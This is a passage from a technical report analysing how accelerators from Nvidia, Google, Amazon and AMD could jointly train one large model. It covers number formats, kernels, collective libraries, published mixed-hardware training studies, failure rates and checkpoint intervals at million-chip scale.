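| Language for hand-written kernels | CUDA | Pallas | NKI |
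| Software for collective exchanges | NCCL | part of Google's XLA software | part of Amazon's Neuron software |

The peak speeds are not directly comparable, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Google's matrix units run twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so at 8 bits the TPU 8t should reach about 6.3 quadrillion operations per second, two and a half times as many as Trainium3. The memory bandwidth given for Rubin is the figure Nvidia announced, but Nexithon Technologies reports that the chips Nvidia ships have 13% less, about 19 terabytes per second.

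Some of this hardware is not yet widely available. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8t as "coming soon," and its predecessor, Ironwood, was the newest TPU that customers could rent. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to other companies in 2027. Google already sells TPUs to several firms, so a single owner could soon have Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips on one campus.

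### Arithmetic units and memory

A GPU runs thousands of small tasks, called threads, at once, a design that comes from computer graphics. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia has since added special hardware for multiplying matrices, fetching blocks of them and storing partial results. In a TPU, numbers flow through a grid of multipliers that pass results directly to one another, so the chip accesses memory less often. Amazon designed Trainium around tiles, which are small blocks of a matrix.

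Every design computes the same matrix products, so these differences don't block a joint run, but they do affect how engineers should divide the work. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to run at peak speed. With 8-bit numbers, this is about 970 for the TPU 8t and 510 for Trainium3. The TPU therefore needs larger matrices, and it would have to wait for data if given pieces just big enough for Trainium3.

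The amount of memory on a chip also affects how fast it can train a model. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, a study by Meta and AMD, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on two GPUs of the same generation. AMD's MI350X, with 288 gigabytes, had room for all the activations and processed 96.4 examples per second. Nvidia's B200, with 180 gigabytes, had to discard many activations and recalculate them, and processed 71.5 examples per second.

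Under data parallelism, each campus can choose the settings that suit its own chips, because the campuses exchange only gradients.

### Number formats and rounding

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different makes of chip cut matrices into different tiles, so they add in different orders and get slightly different gradients from the same data.

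Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips all support bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, but shorter formats vary more. Amazon's Trainium3 reaches its peak speed in MXFP8, according to 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. In MXFP8, each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16, while the industry's standard 4-bit format uses blocks of 32. Two chips that both offer 4-bit arithmetic may therefore round the same numbers differently.

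If a chip lacks a format, software can often imitate it at some cost in speed. The B200 supports TF32, which is more precise than bfloat16, but the MI350X doesn't. Software for the MI350X can split each number into a coarse part and a small correction, both in bfloat16:

(a + a′) × (b + b′) ≈ ab + ab′ + a′b

Here a and b are the coarse parts, and a′ and b′ are the corrections. The product of the two corrections is small enough to leave out, but that still leaves three multiplications instead of one. Zhang and colleagues found that one of Meta's models ran 18% slower on the MI350X than on the B200, largely because of these extra multiplications.

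Rounding should do little harm to a joint run that uses data parallelism, because each campus trains on different text, which changes its gradient far more than rounding does. The campuses need a common format only for the gradients they exchange. Each can use its fastest format for everything else, as long as the gradients are accurate enough.

Chips from different makers might round the optimizer's updates differently. If each site keeps its own copy of the optimizer's data, the sites' copies of the model could then drift apart over hundreds of thousands of steps. Each site kept its own copy in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia, which is safe with identical chips because they turn identical gradients into identical updates.

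Two campuses could avoid this by each updating half of the parameters. Each would send the other its gradients for the half the other updates, then send the updated parameters for its own half. This takes no more traffic than exchanging full gradients.

Meta's experience suggests that rounding differences stay small. It trained tens of models on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the final training errors differed by no more than 0.3%. A lasting 0.3% increase in error would matter for a language model, since the DiLoCo study by Charles and colleagues implies that offsetting it takes about 6% more computing. But 0.3% is the upper limit in Meta's comparison, and Meta used each make of GPU in separate runs rather than combining them in one.

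### Compilers and kernels

A kernel is a short program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA. Google's XLA compiler generates most TPU kernels from a description of the whole model, and engineers can write others in Pallas. Amazon's Neuron software includes a compiler and a language for writing kernels, NKI. A kernel written for one of these systems won't run on the others without translation.

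Each campus can use its own kernels, so they don't prevent a joint run. But rewriting kernels for a different chip takes a lot of engineering time, and a chip can run several times slower with a kernel that doesn't suit it.

Even two makes of GPU can need different kernels. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64. AMD provides tools that translate CUDA code automatically, but the translated code may be slow. For example, when thousands of threads add to the same number in memory, AMD's MI350X can take more than ten times as long as Nvidia's B200, because the MI350X's eight sections have to coordinate every addition. Meta's engineers made one such kernel more than four times as fast by having each block of threads add up its results first and send only the total.

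### The fast networks

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a rack through switches, so data can travel between any two of them without passing through other GPUs. Google wires each TPU 8t chip only to its nearest neighbours, in a layout called a torus, so data for more distant chips passes through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the farthest chips in a 1,024-chip torus are 16 hops apart.

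The torus works well when chips exchange data with their neighbours. It is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may have to send a token to any other. For the TPU 8i, designed mainly for running finished models, Google chose a layout with at most seven hops between any two chips.

The networks also differ in size. Nvidia's Rubin rack and Amazon's 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer each have 20.7 terabytes of memory, while a full group of 9,600 Google TPUs has 100 times as much. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 160 terabytes, not counting activations. Google could fit a dozen copies on one fast network, but Nvidia and Amazon would have to spread a single copy over eight racks or UltraServers.

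Google's engineers would therefore split the model across their chips differently than Nvidia's or Amazon's engineers would. Each parameter's gradient would be in a different place in each system, so software would have to match up the corresponding gradients before adding them. This software takes time to write, but the mismatch doesn't prevent a joint run.

Tensor and expert parallelism cannot currently span different makes of chip, because Nvidia's NVLink, Amazon's NeuronLink and Google's equivalent are separate systems and the ordinary network is too slow for these methods. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, each TPU 8t has 2.4 terabytes per second on the fast network but only 50 gigabytes per second beyond it. Amazon said in December 2025 that it was designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink, so future racks might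 be able to mix Amazon and Nvidia chips.

This barrier barely matters when distant campuses are pooled, because tensor and expert parallelism have to stay within a campus anyway. It matters only if a single campus uses chips from different makers.

### Incompatible collective libraries

Collective libraries are the only layer that blocks every kind of direct exchange between different makers' chips. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HetCCL* that each maker's library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL, runs its own code on the chips and uses hardware features that other makers' chips lack. NCCL can combine different generations of Nvidia GPUs, but it can't include an AMD GPU in an all-reduce.

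An all-reduce is harder to run across different makes of chip than a simple transfer, because the chips have to add the data as well as move it. Each make uses different code for the addition.

Small hardware details also affect the design of these libraries. AMD's RCCL used to send some data in 128-byte pieces, which suit Nvidia's chips but not AMD's, whose memory works in units of 64 bytes. Engineers at AMD and Meta switched to 64-byte pieces, which made some exchanges twice as fast. This and other changes brought RCCL from half the speed of Nvidia's NCCL to within 10–15% of it.

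Older libraries such as Gloo and Open MPI work with accelerators from several makers, but they copy data from the accelerator to the server's main memory, send it over the network and copy it back at the other end. Wang and colleagues found that, for a 2-gigabyte transfer, these copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies that stayed in the accelerators' memory.

That is a serious handicap inside a mixed cluster, where chips exchange data constantly, but it matters less between campuses. Suppose a campus with 100,000 accelerators uses its own library to add up the gradients of a 10-trillion-parameter model, leaving each accelerator with an equal 200-megabyte share of the total. Copying that share to main memory at 50 gigabytes per second takes 4 milliseconds, far less time than sending the total to another campus.

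Faster bridges such as HetCCL use RDMA, which lets network adapters read and write an accelerator's memory directly. Wang and colleagues found that all the makes of chip they studied support RDMA between servers. TPUs and Trainium may need extra work, because Google introduced direct transfers between a TPU's memory and its network adapter only with the TPU 8t, and Amazon's servers use Amazon's own adapters and network protocol.

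### What Meta needed to train on AMD chips

Meta's study is the most detailed public account of adding a second make of chip to a company's training system. Meta trains recommendation models, which select posts and advertisements for users, on tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs. Zhang and colleagues compared the speeds of ten of these models on equal numbers of MI350X and Nvidia B200 GPUs, using 8 to 128 GPUs per model. The AMD GPUs averaged 101% of the Nvidia GPUs' speed, ranging from 82% to 130% for individual models.

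After Meta's engineers got one model running on AMD chips, they made it 1.5 times as fast by tuning the kernels, enlarging the batch and rearranging the data in memory. A pool that skipped this work could lose a third of its new chips' potential speed.

The comparison somewhat favors AMD's chip. Meta cools both GPUs with air, so it limits the B200 to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, while the MI350X runs at up to 1,000. A B200 at full power would probably have been faster. Meta also enlarged some models to use the MI350X's extra memory. A joint run couldn't enlarge the model for only one make of chip, because every campus has to train the same model.

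The results are also less certain for language models. Meta has trained them on more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but the study doesn't report how fast the training ran. In a test with a small language model, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated were still 30% slower on the MI350X than on the B200.

Meta began running finished models on AMD GPUs in 2024 and reported large-scale training on them about two years later, in October 2026, though Meta spent part of that time waiting for a suitable chip. No developer appears to have published how long it takes to port a leading language model. Porting from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs or Trainium should be harder than porting to AMD GPUs, whose design and programming language are much closer to Nvidia's.

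### The state of Trainium's training software

Trainium has been more successful at running finished models than at training new ones. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) attributes this to researchers' need for software that supports the many different designs they try. A finished model changes slowly, so engineers have time to tune it.

PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, used to run on Amazon's Trainium chips through a layer based on XLA. This layer collected operations before running them, so researchers couldn't run a program one operation at a time, as they could on a GPU. It also didn't support PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips, so researchers had to rewrite much of their training code.

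Amazon has replaced this layer with TorchNeuron, which supports PyTorch directly. In principle, moving a program from an Nvidia GPU now requires only changing "cuda" to "neuron" where the program selects its device. Chen and Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis tested Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, liked the new software but ran into several bugs. They consider it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem."

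Amazon's Trainium2 has eight cores, which software can treat separately or combine into larger units. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reported in December 2025 that the best kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted units of one or two cores, for finer control. Most researchers wanted all eight to work as one, but Amazon didn't plan to support this before mid-2026.

Immature software is a smaller obstacle for a pool of leading developers than for an ordinary customer, because leading developers employ engineers who can write their own kernels. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were trained and run mainly on TPUs and Trainium. Both companies had evidently overcome most of the software problems on at least one of these kinds of chip.

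### Anthropic's experience with three makes

Anthropic has more experience with all three makes of chip than most developers. It runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company aims for the same quality of answers whichever make Claude runs on. Every change to the system therefore needs careful testing on all three.

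In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers and was unrelated to the type of chip. The other two occurred on Google's TPUs. In one of these, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The other TPU fault had a longer history and came from a mismatch in numerical precision. To produce a word, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate. Anthropic's programs did this with 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the TPU runs them faster that way. Parts of the program then got different results for which word was most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely word from the list of candidates.

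Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in the compiler. With some batch sizes and versions of the model, a shortcut for finding the most likely words could pick entirely wrong ones. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

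These faults affected models that had already been trained. But a joint training run would depend on the same kinds of compilers and would average every campus's gradients into one model. If a compiler fault made one campus's gradients slightly wrong, the error would reach every copy of the model, with no strange characters to alert anyone. Engineers could catch some of these faults by regularly running the same batch on two makes of chip and comparing the gradients, but they would need to allow for ordinary rounding differences, which could hide a small fault.

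### Are common frameworks and coding agents solving the problem?

Moving a model from one make of chip to another is getting easier. PyTorch and Google's JAX are frameworks that let researchers describe a model without specifying the chip, and software for each make translates the description. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google's newest chips support both frameworks directly. Amazon has made a similar change with TorchNeuron.

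AI coding agents are speeding up the remaining work. At Meta, agents translate CUDA programs for AMD chips, read the error messages and correct the code until it runs. Other agents look for slow kernels and rewrite them. In one case, an agent cut a kernel's running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, which made the whole model train 25% faster.

Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% on dozens of kernels and say agents cut development time about tenfold. One method the agents used on AMD chips also worked on Meta's own accelerators, where it made some kernels about ten times as fast. Zhang and colleagues expect the approach to extend to TPUs and Trainium because both have suitable compilers and kernel languages, but they didn't test this. Chen and Patel also credit coding agents with helping Amazon improve Trainium's software quickly.

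The remaining difficulty depends on the task. In October 2026, Chen and Patel found Trainium's software far less mature than CUDA. Five weeks later, in November, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that software was no longer a huge challenge on Trainium. The October article is about training, where researchers keep changing a model's design, while the November article is mainly about running finished models.

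Agents are most useful when a computer can check their work. A new kernel is fairly easy to check, because it should give the same answer as the old one in less time. Faults like the one in Google's compiler are harder to find, because a test may not use the batch size that triggers them. A joint run would also need tests of the complete system with thousands of chips of each make, and these tests use scarce computing time no matter how quickly agents write the code.

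Common frameworks help less with exchanging gradients. PyTorch can use NCCL on one campus and Amazon's library on another, but Wang and colleagues point out that the two libraries can't carry out a single all-reduce together. The same model code could run on every campus, but engineers would still have to build the connection between the campuses.

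## What happens when unlike chips train the same model?

In small tests, accelerators from different makers have trained one model together at close to their combined speed. This works only if each kind of chip gets work in proportion to its actual speed. Because the makers' software is incompatible, the chips also need an added way to exchange data, either at every training step or only at occasional merges.

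### Dividing the batch by speed

A step of synchronous training ends when the slowest group of chips finishes its share of the batch. Suppose three campuses can process 6, 3 and 1 million tokens per second, or 10 million together, and each batch has 10 million tokens.

| Campus | Speed, million tokens per second | Time with a third of the batch | Time with 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 0.6 seconds | 1 second |
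| Medium | 3 | 1.1 seconds | 1 second |
| Slow | 1 | 3.3 seconds | 1 second |

If each campus gets an equal share of the batch, the step takes 3.3 seconds instead of one, so the pool runs at 30% of its combined speed. The fast campus could have processed the whole batch alone in 1.7 seconds. If the shares are proportional to each campus's speed, no campus waits and the pool runs at full speed.

Even then, the slow campus adds only 11% to the speed of the other two. If connecting it lengthened every step by more than that, the other two would train faster without it.

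Unequal shares also change how the campuses have to average their gradients. Suppose that, for one parameter, the average change is +2 on the fast campus, +4 on the medium one and −1 on the slow one. The plain average of these three figures is about +1.7, but it gives each token on the slow campus six times as much influence as a token on the fast one. Weighting each figure by the number of tokens behind it corrects this:

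(6 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 1 × (−1)) ÷ 10 = 2.3

A single machine processing all 10 million tokens would also have computed +2.3, because it would have added the same contributions in a different order. Splitting the tokens unevenly therefore changes the result only through rounding.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 2,000 steps on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip together, and also on one version alone. The errors differed by only about 0.1%, a gap they attribute to the precision of the hardware.

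### What a wrong speed estimate costs

Each chip's share of the work should depend on how fast it trains the model in question, which can be far from what its specifications suggest. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) compared chips from two unnamed makers. The first maker's chip was 1.17 times as fast as the second's according to their specifications, but about 1.9 times as fast when training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes the difference to the first chip's more efficient kernels and more mature software.

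Suppose two campuses have equal numbers of these chips and divide the batch according to the specifications. The slower campus gets 46% of the text, though it supplies only 34% of the real speed. The pool then runs at

(1 + 1.17) ÷ (1 + 1.9) ≈ 75%

of its joint speed, and the faster campus is idle for 38% of every step.

The ratio of 1.9 is uncertain. In another of the study's tests, each make trained alone, and the second make was faster, at 86 trillion operations per second against 70 trillion. The two makes ran different numbers of layers in that test, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Owners would need to measure their chips on the model and settings they plan to use.

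With data parallelism, the owners can quickly correct a wrong estimate of each campus's speed. They can time the first few steps and move text from the slow campus to the fast one. Each campus already holds the whole model, so no parameters have to move.

### Exchanging data between makers at every step

Different makers' collective libraries can't carry out an all-reduce together. Wang and colleagues built HetCCL to bridge them without replacing them. In simplified form, an all-reduce between two makes of chip works like this:

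1. Each group adds up its own chips' gradients with its maker's library.
2. The groups send each other their totals by RDMA. Ordinary processors direct the transfer, so HetCCL needs no program that runs on both makes of chip.
3. Each group stores the incoming total on different chips from those that hold its own total for the same parameters. Its maker's library then adds the two, as if both had come from its own chips.
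4. Each group distributes the result among its chips.

With the third stage, engineers don't have to write new addition code for every make of chip. Writing that code may be impossible if a maker doesn't let outsiders program its chips at that level. However, the stage adds traffic within each group. All-reduces between makes reached at most 71% of the speed the slower make reached alone.

Wang and colleagues tested HetCCL with Nvidia A800 GPUs and chips from three smaller makers, which they don't name. One maker's chip was an ASIC, a chip designed for a narrow range of tasks, so HetCCL is not limited to GPUs. TPUs and Trainium belong to the same broad category.

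They also trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Nvidia servers combined with servers of one other make, each with eight accelerators. The table's last column compares the speed of each mixed system with the sum of the speeds the two makes reached separately.

| Servers | Speed, compared with two Nvidia servers | Share of combined speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Nvidia | 1 | – |
| Two of the other make | 0.95 | – |
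| One of each | 0.93 | 95% |
| Two of each | 1.56 | 80% |
| Four of each | up to 2.36 | up to 60% |

Mixing chips may account for only part of the drop to 60%. A cluster of eight Nvidia servers would also have lost some efficiency on such a small model, but the experiment didn't include one.

The speed of the bridge, like that of copies through main memory, should matter less between campuses, because the link between them is the tighter limit. If 100,000 accelerators can each send 50 gigabytes per second, then even at 70% of that speed they could send about 200 times what WhiteFiber's 136-terabit-per-second link can carry.

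### AMD and Nvidia GPUs in one pipeline

Splitting a model's layers into a pipeline avoids adding numbers across different makes of chip, because neighbouring groups of layers only pass data to each other. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server with eight Nvidia H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs. Each make held some of the model's layers, and the all-reduces, which add numbers across chips, ran only between chips of the same make.

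The AMD chips ran somewhat slower, so they got fewer layers. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 15 of the 32 layers went to AMD and 17 to Nvidia. For Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, 12 went to AMD and 16 to Nvidia.

The mixed system reached 98.2% of an all-Nvidia system's throughput with Llama and 94.4% with Qwen2. These percentages must be per GPU, because otherwise the mixed system's 16 GPUs would have been slower in total than the all-Nvidia system's eight. On that basis, the mixed system was only about 0.5% slower with Llama, and 2% slower with Qwen2, than the average speed of the two makes of GPU running separately.

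Over 500 steps, the model's error changed in nearly the same way as in training on one make of chip. But getting the training to work took a lot of debugging because it often hung, even though AMD's and Nvidia's libraries offer similar commands.

Hu and colleagues chose not to run all-reduces between the two makes of chip. Their software for linking the chips isn't tuned to either maker's hardware, so they expected the extra communication time to be hard to predict.

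### Why uneven layers are hard to balance

Dividing a model's layers among unlike chips in a pipeline requires balancing speed and memory. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the faster chips had 32 gigabytes of memory each, and the slower ones had 64. Dividing the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B by measured speed would have given the faster chips 21 layers, which didn't fit in their memory. Dividing by memory gave them only 8, and they sat idle 59% of the time while the slower chips processed the other 24.

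Meng and colleagues calculate that this second arrangement used only 35% of the chips' combined speed, which is probably too low. They divide the mixed system's 55 trillion operations per second by 156 trillion, the sum of the two makes' separate speeds. If all these figures are averages per chip, as they are elsewhere in the study, the right comparison is with the average of the separate speeds, 78 trillion. On that basis, the pipeline reached about 70%, which also fits the reported idle time better.

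Their program, MemX, looks for better compromises. For example, chips with little memory can discard their activations and recalculate them later, while chips with more memory keep theirs. MemX measures a few hundred combinations of settings and predicts the rest. It searched 31,240 combinations in 26.5 seconds. Meng and colleagues estimate that an older program, which measures each combination, would have needed about 17 days.

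MemX's predicted times were off by 12% on average, but it was the only one of five programs whose first choice was actually the fastest in a test on 20 GPUs (four Nvidia A100s and eight from each of two other makers). Meng and colleagues tested larger clusters only in simulation.

Layers are also a coarse unit for dividing work. If each group of chips holds five layers, moving one layer changes a group's work by 20%. Text can be divided much more finely. Yu and colleagues point out that each of DeepSeek V3's batches contained at least 251 times as many text sequences as the model has layers.

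### Dividing text between complete pipelines

Yu and colleagues therefore built ETH, a program that runs several complete pipelines in parallel and gives each a different share of the batch. A pipeline processes its share in small portions, so a larger share takes longer but needs no extra memory. Each pipeline can also split its layers differently.

Yu and colleagues tested ETH on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest model used 1,024 Ascend 910B chips, half of one version and half of another. Across the Ascend tests, ETH trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as two earlier programs that balance the work by moving layers. This shows that ETH handles mixed chips better than those programs, but not how much mixing the chips slowed training. Measuring that would have required comparing the mixed cluster's speed with the speed of each chip version on its own.

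ETH's speed advantage grew with batch size. In one series of tests, ETH was at most 1.1 times as fast as the other programs with batches of 4 sequences, but 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast with batches of 4,096. The largest training runs use big batches, so they should benefit from this method.

ETH also lets groups of chips exchange gradients when they split the model differently, as a pool of different chips would. If one group keeps whole layers on each chip and another cuts every layer in half, their gradients don't line up. Padding the smaller pieces with zeros wastes bandwidth, and exchanging every small piece separately creates too many messages. ETH cuts and regroups the gradients into matching blocks, then merges blocks that have to go to the same chips. This made exchanges 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as with padding and 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as with separate pieces.

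Rival firms' campuses would most naturally form pipelines that each use only one kind of chip. Yu and colleagues tested this restriction with two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the much smaller RTX 3090. It made no difference for two of five models, but for the other three, pipelines that could mix them were 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast. Large campuses might lose less speed from the restriction, because each has enough memory for the whole model.

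### Older and newer Nvidia GPUs in two regions

*Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) combined different generations of Nvidia GPUs, including some in different cloud regions. The Zorse program uses data parallelism within groups of well-connected GPUs and pipelines between the groups.

Newer chips often gain more speed than memory. The H100s in one test were nearly three times as fast as the A100s, but had less than 20% more memory, so they couldn't hold three times as many layers. Zorse avoids this limit by keeping only a few layers' parameters on the GPU at a time and moving the others to the server's main memory.

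Zorse trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 4 H100s and 16 A100s at 63% of the GPUs' theoretical speed. Two other programs reached 25% and 23%, and a third ran out of memory.

The largest test used 128 older GPUs of three kinds in two Amazon cloud regions. Zorse reached 39% of the GPUs' theoretical speed with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 15% with a 33-billion-parameter model. Each GPU had at most 24 gigabytes of memory, so the lower speed was due to a shortage of memory as well as the slow link between regions.

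Guo and colleagues also found that each kind of GPU was about as efficient in the mixed clusters as when training only with its own kind. This suggests that most of the inefficiency in the 128-GPU test came from the GPUs and their connections rather than from mixing them. But all the GPUs came from Nvidia, and those within each data-parallel group could use Nvidia's own collective library.

### Making each kind of chip a separate learner

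Loosely synchronised training avoids most of these difficulties. Each kind of chip can form its own learner, with its own compiler, kernels and collective library, and the learners only need a common format for the parameters they merge. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the program that merges them runs on CPUs. A GPU campus and a TPU campus could both send it their parameters as plain data, without a bridge like HetCCL.

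Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the need to work out each campus's share of the batch in advance. If the three campuses with speeds of 6, 3 and 1 use the same batch size, they complete 60, 30 and 10 steps in the same time. The weighting formula then gives their updates weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the same proportions in which a synchronous run would need to divide its batch. If one campus slows down, its weight falls at the next merge.

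*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also explains how long the merging program can wait for slow learners without holding up the others. The learners keep training for two steps while a merge is under way, so the spare time is

2 × step time − time until enough learners report − time for the exchange.

Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, the first learner reports after 1 second and the exchange takes 4 seconds. That leaves 5 seconds to spare. A slower campus that reports 3 seconds after the first can still take part without delaying any learner. Google's researchers found that a flexible wait like this worked better than requiring more learners for every merge.

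Google tried this approach with two generations of TPU, the v5p and the v6e. The trial tested learners that run at different speeds, but both chips come from Google and share much of their software. Anyone combining GPUs and TPUs would also have to make sure that two separate versions of the training program handle the model and the data in the same way.

In November 2026, Core Automation reportedly trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two clusters with different GPUs, about 14,500 km apart and connected by a link of 25 gigabits per second. Sending a full gradient over that link would take about 20 seconds, far too slow to do at every step.

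Separating the learners may make the model slightly worse. But a pool of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips would need only three learners, and in the DiLoCo tests the drop in quality was small with so few.

### How far the tests are from the largest runs

| Test | Chips | Number of chips | Parameters of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD | 16 | 8 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia and one other make | 64 | 8 billion |
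| Guo and colleagues | several generations of Nvidia | 128 | 33 billion |
| Yu and colleagues | two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B | 1,024 | 175 billion |

Leading developers work on a much larger scale. Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) describes how the company's clusters grew from 4,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. The larger figure is about 2,000 times the number of chips in the table's biggest test that combined chips from more than one maker. Meta has since built a still larger, gigawatt-scale cluster. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, say the first phase of this cluster made Meta's recent Muse models possible.

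None of the tests in the table is reported to have used Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The AMD and Nvidia test comes closest to combining leading firms' hardware, but AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's much more than Google's or Amazon's chips do.

Some of the results should carry over to larger systems. Two campuses merge their gradients with the same arithmetic whether each total comes from eight chips or 100,000. Larger batches also make it easier to divide the work evenly.

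Reliability is harder to predict from tests this short. Hu and colleagues checked 500 steps and Yu and colleagues 2,000, while DeepSeek's run took roughly 230,000. A fault that appears once in 10,000 steps would probably have gone unnoticed in either test, but would occur more than 20 times in a run as long as DeepSeek's. In a synchronous run, a hang in one chipmaker's software would also stop all the other makers' chips.

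## How often would a run on a million accelerators fail?

In an ordinary synchronous run, one broken chip can stop all the others. The more chips a run has, the more often this happens:

time between interruptions of the run = time between interruptions per chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip causes one interruption a year, a million chips cause one about every 32 seconds, because a year has about 32 million seconds.

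Real chips fail less often than that. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one per GPU about every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a run on a million GPUs would be interrupted every three minutes, or about 47,000 times in 100 days. A run on the 3.7 million GPUs in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan would be interrupted every 49 seconds, or about every ten training steps.

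### Failure rates since Llama 3

Some newer failure rates are higher than Llama 3's and others are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at around 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a much smaller cluster, where jobs on 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs ran for an average of 56.2 hours between abnormal endings.

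| Source of the rate | Years between interruptions, per chip | Time between interruptions with a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of one a year | 1 | 32 seconds |
| Lablup, 480 GPUs | 3.1 | 1.6 minutes |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 | 1.8 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 5.8 | 3 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (assuming eight per server) | 9.5 | 5 minutes |

Meta's two rates differ by a factor of almost three, and Salpekar and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that new hardware tends to fail more often, as Epoch AI notes. Lablup's rate is probably somewhat too high, because operators ended some of the jobs themselves.

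These rates cover everything that stops a job, not just broken GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a GPU alone at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, so with a million GPUs, one would fail every five to six minutes. Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) notes that even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose a link in less than half an hour.

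Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), with GPUs responsible for 30.1% and their memory for 17.2%. The hardware share was the same in Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, but faulty GPU computation, once the most common cause, had fallen to 7.4% after Meta's engineers fixed specific faults and removed unreliable GPUs.

Removing bad machines helps because they cause a large share of the problems. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the cases where a server stayed out of a large job. The simple formula does not account for these differences, and it treats failures as independent, although a broken switch can disconnect many chips at once.

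### How often to save the model

To avoid starting over after a failure, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the parameters, the optimizer's data and the run's position in the training text. After an interruption, the chips load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since it was saved.

Frequent saving takes time, but infrequent saving means repeating more work. Suppose each save stops the chips for a time c, the saves are t apart and failures come every M on average. A failure will typically strike halfway between two saves, so the extra time, as a share of useful training time, is

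c/t + t/(2M).

This is smallest when

t = √(2cM),

which engineers call the Young–Daly formula. The extra time is then √(2c/M).

In Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval between saves was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. For most of the run the cluster saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes, so saving and redoing lost work took 2.2% of its time instead of the possible 1.3%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same rule and gives an interval of 48 minutes.

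With a million GPUs and a failure every three minutes, saves have to be far quicker:

| Time the chips stop for each save | Best interval | Extra time for saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds, as at Lablup | 80 seconds | 45% |
| 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3 | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 0.32 seconds, with copies in other GPUs' memory | 11 seconds | 6% |

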